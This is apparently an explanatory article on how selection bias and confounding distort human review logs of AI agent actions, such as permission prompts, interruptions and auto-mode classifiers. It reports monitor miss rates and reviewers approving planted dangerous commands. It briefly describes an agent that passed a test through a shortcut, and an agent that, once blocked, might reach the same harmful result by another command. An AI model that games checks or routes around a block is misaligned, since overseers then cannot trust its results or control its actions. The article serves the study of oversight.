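# Selection bias in human review data on AI agent actions

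## What a record of human review contains

Selection bias in human review data is an error in the conclusions people draw from records of approved, rejected and corrected AI agent actions. It arises because people decide which actions to review and when to step in for reasons related to how the work would have turned out anyway. Comparing cases where someone stepped in with cases where nobody did therefore mixes the effect of stepping in with the effect of whatever had already gone right or wrong. Companies use these records to judge agents, reviewers and automated monitors, and to train new systems, so a misreading affects all of that work.

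### An agent's run

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The system is built around a language model, which by itself only produces text. The surrounding software treats part of that text as a request to use a tool (a *tool call*), carries out the request and returns the result to the model. In Anthropic's agent software for developers, this cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer instead of another tool call.

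Suppose, for example, that a customer asks an online shop's support agent to cancel an order. The agent calls a tool to find her account, reads the result, calls another tool to fetch the order, and then proposes a call to cancel it. Of these three calls, only the cancellation would change the shop's database.

A *run*, or trajectory, is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations, from the task to the end. A *decision point* is a moment in a run when a reviewer can let a proposed action through, reject it, replace it or hand it to someone else. The decision point's *history* is everything that happened in the run before that moment, including earlier reviews. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knowing When to Intervene* that reviewing one tool call can change how many more the agent makes, so the number of decision points is not fixed in advance.

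### Where people enter

Review can happen before a person hands over the task, when the agent has a plan, while it acts, or when it delivers its output. Passi and Singh describe these four points in *The Oversight Fallacy*, which they wrote after fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory.

The most familiar form of human review is the permission prompt. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user before it runs a command or modifies a file. The user can agree once, agree and ask not to see such prompts again, refuse, or close the prompt without answering. When reviewing a plan, the user accepts or sends back a whole series of intended steps before the agent takes any of them.

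An interruption differs because the user chooses when to step in, and the reason may have little to do with the agent's current action. Anthropic had a Claude model sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason. In the largest group (32%), users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. In 7%, they had received enough help to continue alone, and in a further 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. An analyst who treats every interruption as disapproval of the agent will therefore misclassify some satisfied users.

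Agents also hand decisions to people. In the same study, Claude Code most often stopped itself to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of such stops), and 11% of these stops were to get approval before acting. Other handoffs follow a fixed rule. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action, replaces the human approver. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user. The person who receives such a handoff therefore sees only runs in which actions were repeatedly blocked.

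Some reviews also take place after the event, and their verdicts can differ from those of an output check. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's data and then average across flies. The agent instead used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's mean, so the result fell within the test's tolerance and the agent passed. The team found the shortcut only when they went back over how the agent had worked.

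### The record, field by field

A *review record* is the entry made at a decision point. A complete record has six fields. The table compares the shop example with the log an organisation can export from Claude Code, as described in Anthropic's documentation.

| Field | Cancelling an order | Claude Code's exported log |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The customer's request and the shop's rules | Length of the user's prompt; the text only if someone switches it on |
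| History | Both lookups, their results, any earlier reviews | Earlier events in the session, without tool arguments or outputs by default |
| Proposed action | Cancel this particular order | Name of the tool; its arguments only if someone switches them on |
| Whether anyone reviewed it | Sent to a supervisor, or executed directly | A label for the source of the decision: settings, an attached script, or one of four user responses |
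| Decision | Approve, reject, replace, or ask the customer for more information | Accept or reject |
| Final outcome | Whether the shop ended up handling the request correctly | Whether the single call succeeded; no result at all for a rejected call |

The bottom row has the most serious gap. The success field covers only the call, which can succeed even when the task fails. Privacy defaults understandably limit what is recorded about the task, the history and the proposed action, but an analyst who knows only that a user rejected a shell command cannot tell whether it would have listed files or deleted many of them.

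Fields that look complete can also be ambiguous. The label "config" covers every decision that the software made without prompting anyone, whether because of project settings, company policy, an inherently safe tool, or permission that the user gave earlier in the session. The entry does not identify which reason applied. When a user grants access for the rest of a session, later calls under that grant are labeled "config" in the interactive command-line version. In non-interactive sessions, they are labeled as the user's own approvals, although nobody looked at them. A count of human approvals across both kinds of session therefore includes these unreviewed calls from the non-interactive sessions but excludes their interactive equivalents.

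Recorded rejections can also be misleading. The log records a rejection when a user closes the prompt without answering. Before version 2.1.216, it also recorded a user rejection after some technical failures of the prompt itself, so some user rejections in older logs were not made by users. An action recorded as accepted may have been corrected first, because the permission step can rewrite a call's arguments before letting it run, and the decision field still reads "accept". The change can be found only by comparing the arguments before and after, which is possible only if someone has switched on argument logging.

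An *intervention* here means any reviewer decision other than letting the proposed action proceed, including replacing the action or handing it to someone else. Some interventions will be missing from a log that records only "accept" or "reject".

Anthropic's records of traffic from outside developers contain even less. Anthropic can analyse single tool calls in this traffic but cannot join them into runs, and a customer's staff may check the agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic never sees. The Claude Code log also has no field for the *reviewer's history*, meaning what the reviewer has already seen and decided, in this run or others. An analyst can rebuild part of it from the order of events. An optional trace adds the time that the agent spent waiting for permission, though a long wait may mean that the reviewer was reading carefully or was away from the screen.

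### What people use the records for

If a supervisor rejects the cancellation in the shop example, the recorded rejection can serve at least five purposes, and it means something different for each.

Someone measuring the agent's reliability counts a rejection against the agent. Anthropic used the records this way when it reported that interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The agent may have improved, or the staff may have become less attentive. Anthropic also reported that the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which suggests that the agent improved but doesn't prove it.

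Someone measuring the reviewer would count the same rejection in the supervisor's favor if the cancellation was wrong and against the supervisor if it was right. The record can't be used to decide which, because the supervisor's opinion is what is being tested. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. They also suggest watching review times and rates of disagreement. If people spend less and less time per decision while approving just as often, their attention may be slipping. This pattern is weaker evidence than a planted error, because easier work would also produce it.

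Rejected actions can be used to test an automated monitor. Anthropic tested the auto mode classifier on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, each of which an employee had denied or someone had flagged afterwards. The classifier let 17% through. This miss rate covers only dangerous actions that people noticed, and the classifier may do better or worse on those that nobody noticed.

A manager deciding where to spend reviewers' time wants to know something else again, namely whether runs end better when somebody checks the cancellations. Sawarni and colleagues build their work around this question. They group decision points by type, for example all proposed cancellations, and ask how much review of that type adds to the final result. The rejection rate is a poor guide here, because a reviewer may reject many calls whose errors the agent would have repaired by itself two steps later. (In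 their own tool-review experiments the reviewer was a model, GPT-6 Luna, and not a person.)

The last use of the record is training, where the rejected cancellation becomes an example of what the agent should avoid and an approved one becomes an example to follow. The developer wants to know whether a careful person with a full view of the situation would endorse the action, but has only the response of whoever happened to review it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this gap can reinforce itself because tired reviewers approve fluent and confident plans, training on those approvals produces more such plans, and the plans become harder to scrutinise. Theirs is a position paper that argues this loop could happen but does not measure it in a deployed system.

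### Approved, safe, and changed by review

Much confusion about review data comes from treating three facts as one: whether a reviewer approved the action, whether the action was safe in its circumstances, and whether review changed the outcome. The third depends on how the run would have gone without review.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that separates approval from safety. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 910 testers approved it and 143 refused. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic makes the classifier and published the comparison to justify turning it on by default, and people may take more care with their own code than with a vendor's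 exercise, so the exact rate deserves some caution. Even so, the rate would have to be wrong by a very wide margin for approval to serve as a measure of safety.

The software never ran any of the dangerous commands, even when testers approved them, so refusing one prevented no damage. The experiment measures how well reviewers recognise danger, but not how much good their refusals do.

A rejection also doesn't imply that an action was dangerous. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission requests, but plans are unlikely to be thirteen times as dangerous. More likely, people reject a plan because they want a different one.

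Blocking an action can improve or worsen the outcome, whether or not the block was correct. When the classifier in auto mode blocks a call, the agent receives the refusal, the reason for it and an instruction to look for a safer path, and then carries on. It might find that path, but it might also reach the same bad result with another command or give up on a task it would otherwise have finished.

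### The outcome that the log leaves out

At the proposed cancellation, the run has two possible outcomes. Y(1) is the final outcome if the reviewer intervenes, and Y(0) is the final outcome if the agent continues, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Only one of the two will happen. If the reviewer intervenes and the run succeeds, the log contains Y(1) = 1, but it doesn't show whether the run would have failed without the intervention (Y(0) = 0) or succeeded anyway (Y(0) = 1).

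The *intervention effect* is the average difference between the two outcomes, with the history h held fixed:

E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | history = h ]

In a hypothetical set of 100 decision points with the same history, 70 runs succeed with or without intervention, 20 succeed only with it, 5 succeed only without it, and 5 fail regardless. Always intervening gives 90 successes and never intervening gives 75, so intervention raises the success rate by 15 percentage points. If the supervisor always intervenes, the log contains the 90 successes, but a reader can't work out the 75, or the effect of intervening, from it.

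Sawarni and colleagues use the same construction, which statisticians call a "blip" effect, but in their tool-call experiments Y(1) is the outcome when the call goes to a reviewer, who may then approve it. They therefore measure what this report calls the effect of review, not the effect of intervention. If approving a call leaves the run as it would have been without review, the effect of review equals the share of reviewed calls in which the reviewer intervenes, multiplied by the average effect of intervening in those calls. For example, a reviewer who intervenes in one call in five and adds 15 points each time adds an average of 3 points per reviewed call. A manager setting a review budget needs the average per reviewed call, but judging whether reviewers' corrections are any good requires the average per intervention.

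Both quantities also depend on what happens later in the run. For example, stopping a wrong cancellation is worth less if a second reviewer would have caught the mistake before it reached the customer than if nobody would have looked again. Sawarni and colleagues therefore define the effect of reviewing a call separately for runs in which later calls may also be reviewed and runs in which none are.

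## How differing histories bias the record

At each decision point, people's choices determine which of the two outcomes, Y(1) or Y(0), is logged. Those choices depend on the run's history, which biases the record in four ways. Reviewers look at only some decision points. They tend to step in when a run already looks bad. When they reject an action, nobody learns what it would have done. Each review also changes the rest of the run, including which later decision points the agent reaches and the state of the work when it reaches them.

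Epidemiologists have long faced the same problems in medical records, and they use narrower terms for them. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) has separate chapters on confounding, where the decision and the outcome share a cause, and selection bias, where the analysis includes only some of the cases. Here, "selection bias" covers both because a review log can easily have both at once.

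### Only some points get a review

Few organisations can have a person check every action, so a rule or a model selects which ones to check. Suppose an automated monitor flags 100 of an agent's 1,000 tool calls for human review and lets the other 900 run. If 30 of the flagged calls and 18 of the unflagged ones are wrong, reviewers who catch every error they see will record an error rate of 30%, while the agent's actual rate is 4.8%.

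The same record also overstates how many errors the monitor catches. If its developer tests it on the 30 errors that reviewers found, it gets a perfect score, because reviewers only found errors that the monitor had flagged. There were actually 48 errors, and the monitor missed 18 of them.

Changes in how calls are selected for review also distort comparisons over time. Suppose the company later lowers the monitor's threshold, so that it flags another 200 calls, 8 of them wrong. Reviewers now find 38 errors in 300 calls, and the recorded error rate falls from 30% to 13% although the agent hasn't changed. With a written rule, an analyst can at least notice this and work out which calls had a chance of review, but no such rule exists when users interrupt an agent because they happened to be watching the screen.

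### Reviewers step in when a run looks bad

If a support agent has failed twice to find a customer's record and proposes to write to the database anyway, a sensible reviewer is more likely to stop the write than if the lookup had succeeded. The run is also more likely to end badly, whatever the reviewer does. The failed lookups are a *confounder*, a feature of the history that affects both the reviewer's decision and the outcome.

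Doctors' records have the same problem, called confounding by indication. Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use the example of AZT, an HIV drug. Suppose doctors tend to start AZT in patients who are doing poorly, judging by signs such as a low count of CD4 cells (a type of immune cell), and the drug has no effect. The records will still show worse results among patients who took more of it.

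A hypothetical set of 1,000 database writes illustrates how large the distortion can get. Of these, 800 follow a clean history and 200 follow a troubled one, with failed calls or contradictory results. Human reviewers usually intervene after a troubled history but rarely after a clean one.

| History | Writes | Writes with an intervention | Success without intervention | Success with intervention | Effect |
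|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 800 | 40 (5%) | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Troubled | 200 | 160 (80%) | 30% | 50% | +20 points |

Intervening makes no difference to the success rate after a clean history and adds 20 points after a troubled one, so its true average effect over all 1,000 writes is +4 points (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 20). Comparing the raw success rates makes intervening appear to lower success by 29 points. Reviewers intervened on 200 writes, and 116 of those runs (58%) succeeded, 36 after clean histories and 80 after troubled ones. They left 800 writes alone, and 696 of those runs (87%) succeeded, 684 after clean histories and 12 after troubled ones.

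The gap splits exactly into two parts. Write I = 1 for a write with an intervention and I = 0 for a write without one. Then:

E[Y | I = 1] − E[Y | I = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | I = 1] + ( E[Y(0) | I = 1] − E[Y(0) | I = 0] )

The observed gap equals the average effect on the cases that got an intervention, plus the difference between the average outcomes the two groups would have had without one. Among writes with an intervention, the average outcome in the log is the average of Y(1), and among the rest it is the average of Y(0). Hernán and Robins call this link between recorded and potential outcomes *consistency*. Subtracting the intervention group's average Y(0) from the gap and adding it back gives these two terms.

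In the example, the 200 writes that got an intervention would have succeeded 42% of the time without one: (40 × 90% + 160 × 30%) / 200. They actually succeeded 58% of the time, so the interventions raised their success rate by 16 points. The other 800 writes succeeded 87% of the time without an intervention. Even if reviewers had never intervened, the first group's success rate would have been 45 points lower than the second's (42 − 87 = −45). The observed gap of −29 points is the sum of this existing difference and the effect of the interventions (−45 + 16).

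Even after removing the −45, an analyst would be left with +16, the average effect on the writes where reviewers intervened. That is the right figure for judging those interventions. Deciding whether to intervene on every write requires the average effect across all writes, which is only +4. It is lower because interventions would have added just 1 point on average to the 800 writes that reviewers left alone, since only 40 of those had a troubled history.

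As a result, better reviewers can look worse. If reviewers intervened on every troubled write and no clean ones, they would capture every available gain, but the log would show 50% success with intervention and 90% without, a gap of −40 percentage points. If they chose writes at random, they would waste four-fifths of their interventions on clean ones, but the log would show the correct effect of +4 points.

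The bias can also run the other way. Some Claude Code users interrupt the agent because they have had enough help and want to finish the job themselves, presumably when things are going well. If people stepped in on 80% of the clean writes and 5% of the troubled ones, the log would show 89% success with intervention and 57% without. The gap would be +32 percentage points, while the true average effect would still be +4. So an analyst who doesn't know why people stepped in can't tell whether the log makes intervention look too good or too bad.

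Comparing troubled writes with troubled writes and clean writes with clean writes removes the bias in this example. The log shows 50% against 30% among troubled writes and 90% against 90% among clean ones. Both comparisons are right, but only because "clean" and "troubled" capture everything the reviewers reacted to that also affects the outcome. Decision-makers often know more than the data contain. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) gives the example of judges and loan applicants, who likely act on private information that researchers can't see.

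Suppose the supervisor in the database example has read the customers' emails and can tell which troubled writes are in the worst shape. She intervenes on 160 that would have succeeded 25% of the time without her, and leaves alone 40 that succeed 50% of the time. Without intervention, troubled writes would still succeed 30% of the time on average, and intervening still adds 20 points to each one's chance of success. But in the log, the writes she intervened on succeed 45% of the time and the ones she left alone succeed 50% of the time. Even among troubled writes, a helpful intervention appears slightly harmful, and nothing in the log would reveal the mistake. The reviewer's own history can also matter, for instance if fatigue makes her more lenient late in a shift, when harder cases happen to come in.

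### Nobody sees what a rejected action would have done

Research on unseen results of this kind often uses bail decisions as an example. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides what happens to the defendant until trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists the options as detention, money bail, release without conditions, and release with conditions such as supervision. Because the law presumes defendants innocent, judges should reserve detention for those at greatest risk of missing their court date or committing another crime. Judges must therefore predict these risks, which raises the question of whether an algorithm would predict them better.

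The court's records don't offer a simple answer. They show whether a defendant came back to court only if the judge released him. If the algorithm would have released someone whom the judge detained, there is no outcome to check that choice against. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, call such data *selectively labeled*: the outcomes that appear in them are themselves a consequence of the choices that people made. (A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict.)

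Rambachan and colleagues write this as Y = D × Y*, where Y* is 1 if the defendant would commit misconduct when released, D is 1 if the judge releases him, and Y is the recorded outcome. A recorded zero can therefore mean that a released defendant behaved well or that the judge never released him. In their other examples, a bank sees a default only if it made the loan and the applicant accepted it, and a hospital learns of a heart attack from a diagnostic test only if a doctor ordered the test.

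*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that a model trained on such data learns the wrong quantity. If X is a person's recorded features, the model estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of misconduct among people with those features whom a judge released. The developer wanted P(Y | X), the chance among everyone with those features. For some people there may be no data at all. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so a model can only extrapolate from other kinds of defendant.

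De-Arteaga and colleagues studied how this affects a model, using 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the data show whether authorities placed the child outside the home within 730 days only for investigated calls. In a partly simulated version, the researchers set the labels so that workers were always right to screen a call out. A model trained only on the investigated calls did not generalize to the calls that workers had confidently and correctly screened out. This failure became visible only when the researchers added the screened-out calls to the test. In the real data, the model gave the confidently screened-out calls fairly low risk scores, so the failure can happen but is not certain.

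A company that trains a monitor on the results of executed database writes runs the same risk. If reviewers always reject commands that delete a table of live customer data, the training set contains no results from such commands, and the monitor must extrapolate their scores from milder ones. Testing whether the monitor could replace the reviewers is no easier, because the test data also come from the reviewers' decisions. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core of the selective labels problem as evaluation data coming from the decision system that people want to improve.

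Disagreement among reviewers helps a little with this bias. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which uses differences between human decision-makers to compare them with a model, even when the humans act on unrecorded information. In agent review, a strict reviewer might reject a write, but the record may include the result of a similar one that a lenient colleague approved. If every reviewer rejects the same kind of write, the record has no results for the method to use.

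### Where agent review differs from bail

A court can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have skipped his court date, so that outcome is visibly missing from its data. When a reviewer rejects an agent's database write, the agent usually carries on, and the log still records whether the run succeeded or failed. For example, a reviewer might reject a write that would have corrupted a customer's account, and the agent might then find the right command and complete the task. The log would then pair a harmful proposal with a successful run. An analyst who used that success as the label for the rejected write would be mislabeling it, and a check for missing data wouldn't catch the error.

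*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists selective labels and the decision's effect on the outcome as separate problems for anyone who learns from past decisions. Its example of the second is enrolment in a medical programme, which can both improve a patient's health and raise the cost of care. A review log has both problems at every decision point. Nobody knows how the run would have gone if the reviewer had intervened instead of approving, or approved instead of rejecting.

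An agent's run also contains many linked decisions. Bail and lending can involve more than one decision too. Rambachan and colleagues observe that a loan depends first on the bank's offer and then on the applicant's acceptance. But a run with ten points at which a reviewer can either intervene or not has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of decisions, and its log contains only one of them. Guerdan and colleagues leave sequential settings out of their framework, so it covers the biases at a single decision point better than those across a whole run.

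Runs can also affect each other. Suppose two agents work from the same stock table, and a reviewer rejects one agent's update. The other agent then reads an old figure and promises a customer an item that has sold out. Hernán and Robins call this *interference*. When this happens, the outcome of intervening in one run has no definite value unless we also specify what reviewers did in the other runs.

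Researchers can sometimes save the state of an agent's run and restore it, which lets them carry out both options and measure the outcome that the log lacks. This is a large advantage over studying bail, where they can't rerun a case with the opposite decision. The method doesn't work for every agent action, because some effects can't be undone, such as a customer having read an email.

### An earlier review changes what comes later

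Reviews early in a run affect which runs reach later decision points. Suppose that 500 runs, half on easy tasks and half on hard ones, all reach a final database write. Easy runs succeed 90% of the time and hard runs 40%, so 65% succeed overall. In another 500 runs with the same mix, an early reviewer reassigns half of the hard tasks from the agent to a colleague. Now 375 runs reach the final write, and 73% of them succeed. The success rate is higher only because there are fewer hard tasks, but someone who looks only at final writes will think that early review made the agent better at them.

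Early reviews also change the state of runs at later decision points, and correcting for this difference can create a bias where none existed. Suppose a company picks 500 of 1,000 runs by lottery for an early human review, which has no effect on final success. In each group, half the tasks are easy (90% success) and half are hard (40%). The log doesn't record difficulty, but it does record whether a run is troubled at the next decision point. Without early review, 20% of easy runs and 80% of hard runs are troubled by then, compared with 0% and 40% with it. The review clears up some of the visible trouble, but a run's chance of success depends only on the difficulty of its task.

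| State at the next point | Without early review | With early review |
|---|---|---|
| Troubled | 250 runs (50 easy, 200 hard): 50% succeed | 100 runs (all hard): 40% succeed |
| Untroubled | 250 runs (200 easy, 50 hard): 80% succeed | 400 runs (250 easy, 150 hard): 71% succeed |
| All runs | 500 runs: 65% succeed | 500 runs: 65% succeed |

The plain comparison in the bottom row correctly shows that early review had no effect on success. But if an analyst compares troubled and untroubled runs separately, as in the database example, early review seems to lower success by 10 points among troubled runs and by 9 among untroubled ones. Averaged over all 1,000 runs, the adjusted estimate is about −9 points, an apparent effect created entirely by the adjustment.

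This happens because early review moved runs between the rows. It cleared all 50 easy runs out of the troubled group, leaving only hard ones. It also moved 100 hard runs into the untroubled group, which lowered that group's success rate. The success rate therefore fell in both groups, even though no individual run got worse. Statisticians call a variable like trouble a *collider* because it has two causes, here early review and difficulty. The lottery made early review independent of difficulty, but the two become correlated once the analyst holds trouble fixed.

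Robins and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine. Adjusting for a measurement that earlier treatment has affected can bias the estimate, even when the treatment has no effect on the outcome, if the measurement and the outcome share an unrecorded cause. In their HIV example, the measurement could be a patient's red blood count, and the unrecorded cause could be the number of stem cells in the bone marrow at the start. In the agent example, the unrecorded cause is the difficulty of the task. If the log included difficulty, the analyst could analyze easy and hard runs separately and would find no effect in either group.

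Holding the later state fixed can also hide a real benefit. Suppose now that all tasks are equally difficult and that trouble lowers a run's chance of success from 80% to 50%. Early review cuts the share of troubled runs from 50% to 20%, which raises overall success from 65% to 74%. But troubled runs succeed equally often with and without early review, and so do untroubled ones. The adjusted estimate is therefore zero, because early review works by preventing trouble and the adjustment compares only runs with the same amount of it. UC Davis' course notes *Treatment-Confounder Feedback* describe how both errors arise from the same adjustment and how the resulting estimate can even have the wrong sign.

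Analysts can't ignore the later state, because reviewers at the next decision point react to it, as they did in the database example. Trouble is both a consequence of the early review and a confounder for the later intervention. The CD4 count has the same two roles in Robins and colleagues' work, since it responds to past AZT treatment and also influences whether doctors start the drug. Including the CD4 count in an ordinary regression distorts the estimated effect of earlier treatment, while leaving it out confounds the estimated effect of later treatment.

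How much differing histories matter depends on the question. To estimate the effect of one intervention given the history before it, an analyst should hold the state of the run at that moment fixed, because it is part of that history. It is harder to estimate the effect of an early review, or of a whole policy such as reviewing every write in a run. If an analyst puts all the reviews and intermediate states into one regression, the coefficient for the early review has no causal meaning. Robins and colleagues instead use the intermediate states to calculate each case's weight.

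Robins had described the underlying problem among factory workers in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (1986). Workers in poor health tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure to whatever is in the factory. Those with long exposures therefore tend to be people who stayed well enough to keep working, and standard analyses may underestimate a hazard whether or not they adjust for leaving. When he reanalysed deaths among copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic, he found a harmful effect on overall and lung cancer mortality that the standard methods had failed to detect.

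An agent run that crashes at its third action gets no more reviews, while one that lasts fifty actions may get a dozen. If an analyst plots success against the number of reviews in a run, review can look helpful simply because the failed runs stopped early.

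## What review logs from deployed agents show

Most published figures on how people review agents' actions come from Anthropic and describe its own product, Claude Code. Outsiders can't check them against the raw logs, and some appear in an article announcing a change to the product. There is little independent evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) looked for earlier work on how developers decide on a coding agent's individual permission requests and found none. The available logs are still useful if the reader keeps track of which people, sessions and actions each one includes.

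### New and experienced users

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had run. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without any manual approval, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

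Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also gives two other possible explanations. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some users may simply have changed a setting that never suited them. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

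It's also possible that few individuals changed. Suppose 800 occasional users auto-approve 15% of their sessions and quit before their fiftieth session, while 200 heavy users auto-approve 40% from the first day. Counting each person once, the average among newcomers is 20%. At 750 sessions only the heavy users remain, and the average is 40%.

The study's sample makes this a serious possibility. It includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the results 152 days later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day and probably differed from the typical newcomer from the start. An analyst could test whether these heavy users changed by looking at their first 50 sessions. If they auto-approved 20% of those sessions, they changed later, but if they already auto-approved 40%, the rise in the curve only reflects which users stayed.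 This comparison still couldn't separate changes in the users from the effects of improvements to the agent over the same months.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) gets closer to measuring change within a person, because it covers people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests (proposed code changes that can be reviewed before they join the main project). Between the lowest and highest tenths of reviewing experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become less careful, or the agents' code may have improved. To tell these apart, the researchers looked at 108 people who had reviewed the work of at least two agents. If one agent's code had improved, approval should have risen much more for that agent than for the others. But this test can't detect an improvement shared by all the agents,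 which is plausible when the models behind them were all advancing.

The rise in auto-approval, whatever its cause, changes which sessions people still review manually. Suppose newcomers and experienced users each run 1,000 sessions. At Anthropic's rates, about 800 of the newcomers' sessions still involve manual approval, but fewer than 600 of the experienced users' do. Experienced users also choose which sessions to approve manually, and they may choose the ones that touch something important. If they reject more prompts than newcomers do, they may be stricter reviewers, or they may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

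Manual review also covers a larger share of simple work than of complex work. In Anthropic's traffic from outside developers, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. These estimates come from a Claude model that sometimes classified tool calls as having human involvement when they had none, so both figures are upper bounds.

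### What a 97% approval rate can mean

In August 2026, Anthropic took the high approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts (97%, although users reject 39% of plans) as a sign that many users click through them by reflex, while acknowledging that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If they are, the approval rate reveals very little about reviewers' attention. Let p be the share of prompts that are dangerous. Then:

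approval rate = (1 − p) × P(approve | safe) + p × P(approve | dangerous)

If 5 prompts in every 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejects only those five has an approval rate of 99.5%, just half a percentage point below someone who approves everything without reading it. Real users approve 97%, rejecting 30 prompts in 1,000, so under this assumption they rejected at least 25 for some reason other than danger. The approval rate can't show whether the five dangerous prompts were among the 30, which is why Anthropic also ran its test with planted commands.

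The approval rate also depends on which prompts users still see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Suppose a developer approves 970 of 1,000 prompts, then writes a rule for a routine command that accounts for 600 of the approvals. If her work and judgment stay the same, she now approves 370 of 400 prompts, and her approval rate falls from 97% to 92.5%.

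In an earlier article, Anthropic reported an acceptance rate of 93%. The increase to the later figure of 97% could reflect less attentive users, a better agent, or a different mix of users and prompts. Anthropic did not explain how it calculated either figure, so the increase is not good evidence for any of these explanations.

Counting more routine actions in the denominator raises the approval rate, even if the reviewer is no more lenient. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that it needs approval to leave. In tests on internal traffic from March 2026, an automated reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox, which OpenAI also expressed as a 99.93% approval rate across all actions. If the second figure counts every action inside the sandbox as approved, only about 8% of actions needed a decision (0.07 / 0.9).

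People who approve actions quickly may still check the work later. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 201 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. These are self-reports, but they suggest that permission logs alone can understate how carefully developers review an agent's work. However, reviewing the code later can't prevent damage done by the approved action itself, such as deleting a database.

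### Comparing auto mode with manual approval

In its August article, Anthropic also cited two comparisons from real use to justify making auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans. Among sessions flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic also said that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests).

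| | Serious harm in flagged sessions | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the mode | Users or their administrators | Users or their administrators |
| How cases entered the sample | Anthropic's safety pipeline flagged the session in May or June 2026, and the account had opted in to data use | Team and Enterprise adopters; Anthropic gave no period, comparison group or adjustment |
| Who graded the outcome | A model scored how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action | Nobody; the measure is a count |
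| What a causal reading requires | Similar users and tasks in both modes, with flagging and grading that work equally well in both | Adopters who would otherwise have shipped as much as the comparison group, with pull requests of similar size and quality |

"Serious" here means at least 7 on a ten-point scale, the level of deleting rows from a production database. The gap held at every severity level that Anthropic tested. But these are rates among flagged sessions, while someone choosing a mode wants the rates among all sessions. Within each mode, the two are related as follows:

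P(harm | flagged) = P(harm) × P(flagged | harm) / P(flagged)

The comparison therefore gives the correct ratio of harm between the two modes only if the ratio of the last two terms is the same in both. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 sessions in each contain serious harm, all of which the pipeline flags. In manual mode it also flags 937 harmless sessions, so 6.3% of the flagged sessions contain serious harm (63 / 1,000). In auto mode, suppose the pipeline also reacts to the classifier's blocks, and so flags 2,562 harmless sessions. The rate is then 2.4% (63 / 2,625). These rates match Anthropic's figures, even though auto mode prevents no harm in this example. The article didn't explain what makes the pipeline flag a session, so readers can't tell how close the example is to what happened.

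Confounding can also affect the comparison. A developer who is about to change a production database has good reason to keep manual approval on, and Anthropic recommends reviewing such high-stakes changes by hand. Serious harm would then be more common in manual sessions even if both kinds of review worked equally well. But auto mode lets the agent work longer without stopping, which gives it more chances to do harm. If that effect is stronger, the comparison understates auto mode's benefit.

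The grading could also favor auto mode. When the classifier reviewed a harmful action and let it through, it had either missed the harm or wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. If the grading model makes similar mistakes, it will miss more harm in auto mode sessions than in manual ones. And a person didn't necessarily approve every harmful action in a manual session, because an allow rule may have let some run without a prompt.

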